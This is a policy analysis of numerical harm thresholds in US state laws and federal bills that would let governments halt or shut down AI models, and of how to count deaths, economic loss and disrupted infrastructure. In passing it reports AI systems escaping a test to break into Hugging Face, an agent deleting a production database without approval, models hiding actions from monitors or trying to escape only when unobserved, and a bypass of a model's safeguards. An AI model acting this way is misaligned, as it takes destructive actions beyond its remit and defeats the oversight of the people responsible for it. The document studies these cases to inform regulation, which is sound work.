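A developer could create a halt rule for itself under SB 53. Its framework must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, and it must comply with what it wrote. If it promised to stop training after any loss of control that injured someone, but kept training, the state could fine it. But it could also change the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders already use these frameworks to hold companies to account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*,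 reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only when it has not filed a current disclosure statement or has not paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. In Illinois the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The ban does not depend on harm, so a developer whose model had just killed 51 people could keep training the next one if it had met these filing and payment requirements.

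### Whether 50 is too high or arbitrary

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Wiener called that a mistake. The July 2025 version of the bill could well have covered it, as a loss of control that damaged another company's property. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

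Lowering the casualty threshold to ten, or even one, would not have brought the break-in under the law, because the harm was to computers. The remedy is to count property damage again or to count the escape itself.

Misuse provides the better argument that a threshold of 50 is too high, because no lower category covers it. If a model gives expert help with a weapon that kills 40 people, the state should want to know, and it is hard to see what anyone gains from leaving the report optional. The committee defended a high threshold on the grounds that the law should capture only the direst situations. That argument works better for planning than for reporting. Preparing for a pathogen that could kill 51 people is mostly the same work as preparing for one that could kill 5,000, so a high threshold for planning leaves out little and spares companies from writing plans for minor accidents. Reporting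 40 deaths takes only a few hours, so a high threshold for reporting saves companies little work.

The charge that 50 is arbitrary is harder to answer, since the committee gave no reason for it. The committee also didn't defend the exchange rate between lives and money implied by pairing 50 with $1 billion. One reply is that any exact figure is partly arbitrary but still easier to apply than a word like "serious". Another is that choosing 50 or 100 in SB 53 hardly changes a company's safety plan, and the other three categories require reports of many smaller incidents. Both replies are reasonable for a law about planning and reporting. In a halt rule, the same figure could decide whether a company stops training after 45 deaths, so the rule's drafter should publicly justify it.

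An arbitrary figure is also less of a problem if someone has to review it. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto advised lawmakers to include ways to update specific numbers in AI rules, and even to replace the metrics. California followed this advice only in part. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York and Illinois require their regulators to include any recommended changes to the law in their annual reports, so those regulators could also recommend changing the level of harm.

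## US proposals that tie a damage level to a shutdown order

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a model after a disaster, but several proposals from the second half of 2026 would. Most of them are in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to setting a severity threshold because it specifies how much harm must already have happened: ten deaths or $100 million. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

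### The four triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A "covered incident" is any one of four things:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
2. conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
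3. the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the trigger for unintended conduct has a damage level. That level is far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's SB 53, and the bill does not limit it to a list of crimes and weapons. It would therefore cover the case of the AI medical assistant whose wrong doses killed 200 patients, which SB 53 would probably not cover. But injuries do not count, so an incident that killed nine people and paralysed 300 would have to qualify through its economic damage, which the bill does not define. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not exclude falls in a company's share price, so stock market losses after an AI mishap could arguably meet the $100 million threshold.

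The other three triggers require no damage. An assistant that hides one deleted file from a logging tool meets one of them because it has concealed an action. Under SB 53, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which this bill does not require.

The loss-of-control trigger is the hardest to apply. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The operator presumably shared the agent's goal, but nobody had approved its method, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had violated every principle it was given. The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying an instruction in a context involving critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", so whether this was a covered incident would depend on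 whether a software company's database is "high-stakes".

A hospital's scheduling database is surely a dangerous setting. Four people died in the hospital case, well short of the threshold of ten. But if the hospital group had told its agent to delete only old files, the government could call the deletion a loss of control without counting the deaths. The threshold therefore matters mainly when a system does its assigned job badly, as the medical assistant did. When a system hides what it does, resists shutdown or disobeys in a dangerous setting, a single event of any size is enough.

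### How an order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would determine whether a covered incident has occurred after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If one has, the Homeland Security Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order could require the company to suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, cut off every user, stop running the model or shut down the whole system.

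The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. After the hospital incident, a proportionate order might disable only the agent's ability to delete files.

Because the triggers are so broad, the proportionality requirement, rather than a severity threshold, is the main limit on the government's response. The statute determines whether the government may act, and an official then judges how bad the incident was and chooses a proportionate response.

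A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and not answering counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For the smallest company the bill covers, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue from the technology. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, though the government could also sue to make it comply.

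The bill sets no condition for ending a shutdown, and orders do not expire. A developer that fixed the fault after three months would have missed both deadlines for challenging the order and would have no set procedure for getting it lifted.

### Whether an order could stop training

The bill's list of actions leaves out training, but an order "may include" the listed actions, so it might also go beyond them. A Secretary could try to halt training by arguing that this was proportionate. The developer would reply that the bill is about models already in use. The bill covers companies because they sell access to a model, and its milder steps are called "deployment corrections". The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also refers to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue".

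The developer has the better argument. A drafter who wants a training run to stop after ten deaths would have to write that threshold into the rule and justify the number separately.

### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Without the exclusion, every successful attempt to make a model misbehave could bring a shutdown order, so companies would test less, or more gently.

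On a plain reading, the bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill, because that incident began in a test. OpenAI's internal evaluation had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

The sponsors could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that nobody controlled the environment once the models had reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so that phrase carries no such condition. The text is dated 13 July, apparently before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters may not have considered this kind of case.

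The exclusion would be clearer if it depended on where the effects occur. Misbehaviour in a test, such as a failed escape attempt, would not count as long as its effects stayed inside the test environment. An escape that reached another company's servers would count as an incident, even if it began during a test.

There is still a case for treating behaviour outside tests as especially worrying. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on another bill, points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes could train its model to stop trying to escape, or could end up with a model that tries only when nobody is watching. Deception outside a planned test would be evidence of the second, worse outcome.

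### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already taken frontier models out of service once, without any threshold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the model find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

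The department barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic then redeployed the models.

Lieu argues that this episode shows why the government needs his bill. Officials had to improvise with a trade law that wasn't designed for AI emergencies, and they had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. He is right that the trade law was a poor tool for dealing with a flaw in one model's safeguards, because its restriction on foreigners in practice cut off Americans too. An order to disable the risky capability might have been enough.

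But Lieu's bill would probably not have allowed that order either. Nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and the models had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. One could argue that this was a loss of control, because a model with its safeguards bypassed pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Even then, the testing exclusion would apply, because the researchers who bypassed the safeguards were presumably running a test.

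The Secretary can give an order only after a covered incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the bill's passage on the milder steps that companies may have to be capable of taking, and it does not let the Secretary order those steps before an incident. Public descriptions of the bill are often broader. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous", and Lieu writes of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

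Three of the bill's four triggers require no damage, so the government could shut down a model for lying to its monitors before it hurt anyone. The bill does not cover a model that does exactly what its users ask when some of them may be planning an attack, which was the worry in June. No severity threshold can address that risk, because the harm has not happened yet.

### Proposals that use a risk of 50 casualties

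The FRONTIER Act, which would regulate frontier developers more generally, can address harm that has not yet happened. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, outlines its provisions in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

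This bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged from SB 53. Its figure of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage refers to potential harm, so the Secretary could act before any harm occurs.

This risk threshold is incomplete because it doesn't specify a probability. The risk must be "foreseeable", "material", and either present or impending. Suppose analysts see a 1% chance that a group already using a model will release a pathogen and kill thousands. The number of deaths is easily high enough, but the Secretary still has to decide whether a 1% chance is material, and two Secretaries could reasonably disagree.

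The bill controls this discretion through procedure:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
- Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.
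- The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Outside auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would have suited the June episode better than Lieu's bill. The Commerce Department could have notified Anthropic of the flaw, then restricted the models for up to 45 days if the company did not fix it. But the department would have had to make a case that the flaw could lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could not have used export law to avoid this requirement, because the bill would be the only way any federal body could restrict a model on these grounds.

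The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control even if it injured nobody. But the Secretary could stop the model only after finding that it might soon cause a catastrophe, and a break-in to get test answers is weak evidence of that on its own. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the bill's strongest provisions apply only at the level of 50 casualties or the equivalent in money.

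Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with much the same damage level. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, gives it as more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics objected to the damage level, complaining that the bill lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

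The complaint is partly unfair, since the government could act on an imminent risk before 50 people died. It is fair to object that a model likely to kill 40 people would fall below the level, and that no other federal agency could step in. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power, because it lost two models to that power in June. That interest is a reason to want someone else to make the argument for 50, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

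### Proposals that leave the level to judgment

Three other proposals appear to set no numerical damage threshold. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Its three sponsors want "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". They have not yet introduced the bill, and their announcement does not quantify the danger.

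California's recommendations came out a day earlier, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", but again give no damage figure. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could impose this cap, which would restrict development directly, without waiting for an incident.

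Two details make California's plan more definite than the word "emergency" suggests. The state would use several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). It could order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A refusal is much easier to establish than an emergency, but this condition would not cover a company that cooperates and still fails to contain the system, or one that agrees to act and then takes a week to do so.

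Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and that the senators had not settled how much power to give the government. They had published no text. The power to block releases would not let the government stop a model already used in hospitals, or one that escaped during testing.

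| Proposal | Number or judgment | What must have happened | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million for unintended conduct; no minimum for the other triggers | A covered incident, which may be harmless | Operation of a model and access to it |
| FRONTIER Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Nothing, if the risk is imminent | Development, release and internal use |
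| Anthropic's proposed bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Nothing, if the risk is imminent | Advanced models, through the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Judgment: "serious and immediate danger" | Nothing, if the danger is immediate | Dangerous models |
| California's recommendations | Judgment: "an emergency" | A company's refusal to contain a system | Operation of AI systems; separately, recursive self-improvement |
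| Senate draft | Judgment: the model is unsafe | Nothing | Release |

None of these proposals is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Some of these proposals are still changing. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the OpenAI incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an updated version would add civil penalties for near misses and widen incident reporting. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect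 Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### Fixed numbers or official discretion

Under both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary *may* issue an order once the conditions hold but doesn't have to, whereas a strict halt rule would require one. Even if 500 people died, the Secretary could lawfully do nothing. The thresholds in these bills therefore limit the government's power over companies without guaranteeing the public a shutdown. A legislature that wants a certain number of deaths to halt development has to write "shall" instead of "may". It should then choose the number more carefully, because officials won't be able to disregard a false alarm.

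Even as a limit, a number does more than tell developers what to prevent. It gives a court something to check, and it makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the AI Kill Switch Act, already accuses the Trump administration of regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria". Bureau of AI makes the related point that whoever holds the power will have to work out under pressure what California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" mean. A number also makes inaction visible. If the law sets the threshold at ten deaths and twelve people die, reporters will ask the Secretary why the model is still running.

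The case for discretion is that a numerical threshold covers only the harms its drafters thought to count. The flaw in Fable 5 would not have triggered any threshold based on deaths. Counting also takes time. Investigators might need weeks to attribute the four deaths in the hospital case to the agent, while an official could see on the first day that the same agent was running in other hospitals. For these reasons, ARI (2026) wants to keep some discretion even in a system built on federal standards. The government could intervene against an imminent threat that current standards don't adequately address, provided a court promptly reviewed the decision.

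Officials should have less discretion over orders with larger effects. If an order disables one capability for two weeks, a mistaken judgment does little harm, so it makes sense to let an official act on weak evidence. An order that stops a company's training for six months could cost billions of dollars, so the law should require stronger grounds, such as a set number of deaths or a written finding that a court can review. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this logic by allowing a provisional order on weaker grounds and ending it after 45 days. The AI Kill Switch Act does the reverse, since one concealed action can justify an order that never expires.

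The bill's low triggers would be much easier to defend if they permitted only short and narrow orders. A harmless act of concealment might allow the government to restrict the model for a few weeks while engineers investigated. Ten deaths could permit a longer shutdown, with stated conditions for ending it. Reporting could have a separate, lower threshold, which the sponsors could set in another bill. Moran introduced one on incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

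## Choosing what to measure: deaths, money or disrupted infrastructure

The US laws and bills that set a numerical threshold all combine a count of people with a sum of money, and EU law adds disrupted infrastructure. Drafters can use these measures alone or together. The measures differ in how soon after an incident they can be established, how easily a developer can dispute them and which dangers they miss.

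### Deaths

Officials register deaths whether or not an AI developer cooperates, so the number of deaths is rarely in much doubt. It is harder to decide which deaths the incident caused. If an AI system running a chemical plant releases a toxic gas and 12 workers die on the spot, investigators will have most of the count within a day. Indirect deaths take far longer to count, and some may never be provable case by case.

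In the hospital case, suppose the diverted ambulances carried 40 critically ill patients, and the delay raised each patient's risk of dying from 20% to 30%. On average, 12 of the 40 would die instead of eight, so the delay would cause about four deaths. But the chance that the delay caused any particular one of the 12 deaths is only one in three. The European Commission's test counts a harm only if it probably would not have happened without the incident, so an investigator who applied the test to each patient separately would count no deaths. A halt rule can avoid this result by accepting a statistical estimate for the whole group, though the estimate might take months and the developer would contest its assumptions.

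The developer may also be the wrong party to count deaths. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires cloud companies and similar firms to report any incident that has caused a death or could cause one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets out the details, gives the example of an incident that makes health care or emergency services unavailable. But it doesn't require companies to collect information they can't access, and a cloud company can't access hospital records. That limit is reasonable for a reporting duty, but in a halt rule it would leave out many indirect deaths, so a health ministry or an independent investigator should keep the count.

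The count also needs a closing date. Some victims die weeks after an accident, and a patient whose cancer an AI system missed may die years later. Counting only deaths within 30 days gives a firm figure after a month but excludes most deaths from missed cancers. An open-ended count would include them, but the developer could never rule out an old incident reaching the threshold.

Counting serious injuries makes the measure less dependent on luck, since the same explosion might kill three people or maim them. But people can disagree about which injuries are serious. California's SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so if a court borrowed the Commission's broad reading of serious harm to health, 51 patients who each spent an extra night in hospital would reach California's threshold. The Commission also includes serious psychological illness, and doctors could argue for years about whether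 a chatbot caused it. A drafter could count only permanent injuries, or give injuries less weight than deaths, for instance by counting ten injuries as one death.

A death count, however accurate, would leave out an incident in which a model emptied a million bank accounts or shut down a power grid in mild weather without killing anyone.

### Money

Money is an attractive measure because it can cover almost any kind of harm. But the total depends heavily on which losses the rule includes, as a large software failure in 2024 showed.

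On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. AI was not involved. The outage grounded planes, shut businesses and stopped markets (Gorelick, 2024), but destroyed very little. The computers worked again once technicians removed the faulty file.

*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the insurance company Parametrix, estimates the direct loss from the outage at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of them were disrupted. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the loss as lost revenue and extra expenses, with $1.94 billion of it in health care, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. The health-care figure measures what the companies lost, so it would have been much the same if patients had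 died.

Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this loss, because large companies carry much of the risk themselves and their policies have low limits. The law firm Reed Smith reported estimates of worldwide insured losses ranging from $400 million to $1.5 billion. The same outage therefore falls far below or far above a $1 billion threshold, depending on how loss is defined.

| What the rule counts | Loss from the CrowdStrike outage | Above $1 billion? |
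|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Close to zero | No |
| Insured losses of the largest US companies | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion | Possibly |
| Insured losses worldwide | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | Possibly |
| Lost revenue and extra expenses of the largest US companies | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| The same, plus knock-on losses at other companies | More than $5.4 billion, but Parametrix made no estimate | Yes |

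If an AI agent had sent out the faulty CrowdStrike update, lost revenue would probably have counted toward the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, because the bill doesn't define "economic damages". Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the average loss for an airline at $143 million, so one airline's cancelled flights could have been enough for a shutdown order.

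*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses narrower wording, "damage to, or loss of, property". A developer would argue that an airline with cancelled flights has lost income but that its property is intact. The version before the California State Assembly in July 2025 referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which would have given the airline a better argument. This change in wording could matter more here than raising the threshold from $1 billion to $3 billion.

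Estimates of economic loss are available quickly but remain uncertain. Parametrix published its estimate five days after the outage, using a financial model rather than the companies' accounts. Parametrix also sells insurance against this sort of failure, so it benefits when people take outages seriously. Months later the Society of Actuaries was still quoting the same estimate. Insured losses become more certain over time, because insurers eventually pay a definite sum, but they are a poor measure of severity because they leave out uninsured victims. If false invoices ruined 10,000 uninsured shopkeepers, the insured loss would be zero.

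A drafter who wants to count economic loss can borrow a definition from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer failures at banks and other financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) lists what a firm must add up:

- stolen funds that the firm is liable for
- replacement of software, hardware and infrastructure
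- extra staff costs, including overtime
- penalties under contracts, and compensation to customers
- lost revenue
- the cost of communications, lawyers and technical investigators

The firm leaves out ordinary maintenance, later improvements and insurance premiums. It does not subtract money it recovers, so an insurance payment doesn't make the incident look smaller. If it doesn't know the exact amounts, it must estimate them.

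This list works for one firm's losses, but a halt rule would have to add up the losses of many victims, and some would be counted twice. If an airline reimburses a stranded passenger for a $300 hotel bill, the airline bears the whole loss, so an investigator who adds the bill to the reimbursement counts the same $300 twice. Lost revenue also overstates the harm when customers delay their purchases, since a shop that closes on Friday may sell most of the same goods on Monday.

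Inflation also lowers the real value of a dollar threshold. At 3% a year, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would be worth about $74 million in today's money after ten years, so the Act would apply to less damaging incidents without a vote in Congress. The bill provides for annual updates, but only to the definitions of the companies and technology it covers. One added sentence tying the figure to a price index could fix this.

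Measuring damage in money gives more weight to harm in rich places. An hour's stoppage at a stock exchange could cost more than a month without clean water in a poor rural district. Money is also a bad measure of the harm from stolen model weights, because their danger depends on what the thief does with them and has little to do with their market price.

### Disrupted infrastructure

Disruption is usually the quickest of the three to measure. A power company knows within hours how many customers have lost power, and its logs record when the outage began. In the hospital case, everyone would have known by the second day that six hospitals were turning ambulances away, while counting the deaths might have taken weeks.

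The EU already uses numerical criteria for disruption, though only to determine whether a company must report an incident. The thresholds are therefore much too low for a halt, but they show what a usable definition contains.

| | DORA: banks and other financial firms | NIS2: cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 | More than 5% of the service's EU users, or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour |
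| Time | An incident of over 24 hours, or over 2 hours' downtime in a service that supports critical functions | Over 30 minutes of complete outage |
| Money | Over €100,000 | Over €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
| How the criteria combine | A critical service, and usually at least two thresholds | Any one is enough |

DORA also has thresholds for lost data, effects in two or more EU countries and damage to reputation. Any media coverage meets the reputation threshold, so the failure of a critical bank service counts as a "major incident" if it costs the bank €110,000 and a newspaper reports it. A halt rule should leave out reputation, because otherwise media coverage would help determine when training stops.

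Percentages are also unsuitable, because a halt rule needs an absolute number. They make sense when each firm reports on itself, but if a bank has 300 clients, 10% is only 30 people.

The EU's counting methods are more useful than its levels. Under DORA, downtime lasts until the service is back to its earlier standard and the firm has cleared any backlog. By that method, if a hospital restarts its system on Wednesday but finishes the postponed operations on Friday, the system would count as down until Friday. NIS2 excludes scheduled maintenance. Under NIS2, a company that can't calculate how many users were affected must also use its estimate of the highest possible number, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.

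Both sets of rules also count incidents that are individually too small as one incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together reach the required level (for NIS2, the level of financial loss). A similar clause that added up losses over a year would avoid SB 53's restriction to a "single incident" and treat the year-long fraud against pensioners as one loss.

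Setting a minimum number of people affected and a minimum duration is safer than multiplying people by hours, which can give very different events the same score. A million people without electricity for an hour and a thousand people without it for six weeks both come to about a million person-hours. An hour without power is a nuisance for most people, while six weeks without it in winter could kill some of them. The rule also needs a list of essential services, such as power, water, hospitals, emergency calls and payments, because losing access to a shopping site for a day does little harm, even if it affects a million people.

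The EU AI Act counts a disruption of infrastructure only if it is irreversible. A threshold for halting development should give reversibility less weight. DORA and NIS2 have no such condition. The CrowdStrike outage would easily meet their criteria at many firms, but not the AI Act's, because the computers recovered. Engineers often can't tell in the first week whether they will be able to restore a damaged system. A rule based on duration works better because it can treat a loss as permanent if the service is still down after, say, 30 days, without waiting for experts to agree.

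The developer will dispute the cause of an outage but will have little to dispute about its size. NIS2 and the EU's rules on critical infrastructure apply according to whether an essential service failed, whatever technology was behind the failure, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). An authority applying a halt rule could therefore use the reports that operators already file to establish how many people were affected and for how many hours, and investigate only whether an AI system was responsible.

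A threshold based on disrupted infrastructure would miss harms that leave services running. A poisoned food supply, a new pathogen in its first weeks or a wave of fraud might not disrupt any of the listed infrastructure.

### The exchange rate between deaths and dollars

A threshold of "50 people or $1 billion" treats the two harms as equally serious, which implies a value of $20 million per person. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at 10 deaths or $100 million, which implies $10 million per death. Neither legislature has explained its ratio of dollars to people.

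US agencies compare deaths with money using an official figure, the value of a statistical life. This is the amount a population would pay to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, currently sets it at $14.2 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, which would prevent one death on average. The figure doesn't put a price on any particular person's life, but agencies use it to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth its cost.

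| Rule | People | Money | Implied rate per person | Value of that many lives at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.42 billion |
| SB 53, final version | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $710 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 | $100 million | $10 million | $142 million |

California halved the number of people in its threshold but kept the dollar figure the same, which doubled the implied dollars per person, perhaps without noticing. New York did the same when it amended *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the version its legislature first passed.

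If a threshold's implied value per death is below the official value, the money part is easier to reach than the deaths part. At the official value, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million is equivalent to seven deaths, yet an incident that killed nine people and did little damage would fall short. Under SB 53, the deaths part is easier to reach. Fifty-one deaths meet the threshold, but $900 million in property damage, equivalent to 63 deaths, does not.

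SB 53's exchange rate between deaths and money is less clear than it looks because the law counts serious injuries the same as deaths. If a death is valued at about $14.2 million and a serious injury at a tenth of that, 51 deaths are equivalent to about $724 million and 51 serious injuries to about $72 million. But the law treats both as equivalent to $1 billion in damage.

Separate thresholds for deaths and damage can also miss incidents that combine the two. An attack that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage reaches neither of SB 53's thresholds, although the total is nearly $1.5 billion if each death is counted at the official value. A rule could convert deaths into dollars, add the damage and compare the total with a single limit. That would cover the mixed case, but every dispute about lost revenue would then affect the total, and many people would object to putting a dollar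 value on deaths. A simpler solution is a lower pair of thresholds that must both be met, such as 25 deaths and $500 million of damage.

A drafter doesn't have to match the official value, which helps agencies decide how much to spend on safety. At $14.2 million per death, the CrowdStrike outage was equivalent to a disaster that killed 380 people, and few people would say it was that bad. Large companies absorbed much of the loss, and some of it was revenue they could earn later. A threshold that counts such losses can reasonably require more money per death. The AI Kill Switch Act does the opposite by combining the broader definition of loss with the lower rate.

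Any rate will also go out of date. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and $9.9 million in 2016, and has risen with prices and real incomes. The bill's $10 million per death would have nearly matched the department's figure ten years ago.

### How the causal wording changes the count

A number of deaths means little until the rule states how the AI system must be connected to them. The laws and bills use three main wordings:

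- **"Directly or indirectly leads to"** (EU AI Act). The Commission's test applies, even if a person's decision came in between.
- **"Materially contribute"** (SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws). The laws don't define this. It suggests that the model must play a significant part, but perhaps not a decisive one.
- **"Causes"** (AI Kill Switch Act). The bill doesn't define this either. A court might apply the same test as the Commission, or it might decide that a later human mistake breaks the link.

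Suppose an AI system reads lung scans for a chain of clinics, a software change makes it miss blood clots, and 60 of the affected patients die. Investigators sort the deaths into three groups:

- Eight patients went home without any doctor looking at the scan. A correct reading would have saved them.
- For 37 patients, a doctor looked at the scan and wrongly accepted the system's result. A correct reading would have saved them too.
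- Fifteen patients were already so ill that they would probably have died anyway, but the missed clot weakened them and played a significant part in their deaths.

| Wording | Deaths that count | At least 10? | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Causes", if a doctor's mistake breaks the link | 8 | No | No |
| "Causes", if it doesn't | 45 | Yes | No |
| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | 45 | Yes | No |
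| "Materially contributes" | 60 | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of ten deaths would not be met if "causes" is read narrowly, but a threshold of more than 50 would be met if the rule says "materially contributes", so the rule with the higher number would be stricter for the developer. This compares only the wording, since SB 53's list of covered conduct would probably exclude a misread scan. Legislators who negotiate between 10 and 50 could lose what they gained if they leave the verb undefined.

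"Materially contributes" usefully covers harm with several causes, as most accidents with AI tools will probably have. But a developer could dispute how large a contribution must be to count as material. The New York State Senate text also says that nothing in the law prevents a large developer from asserting that another person or factor may be responsible. That is fair when a company faces a fine, but in a halt rule the same argument could delay the halt for months unless the rule sets a deadline for settling it.

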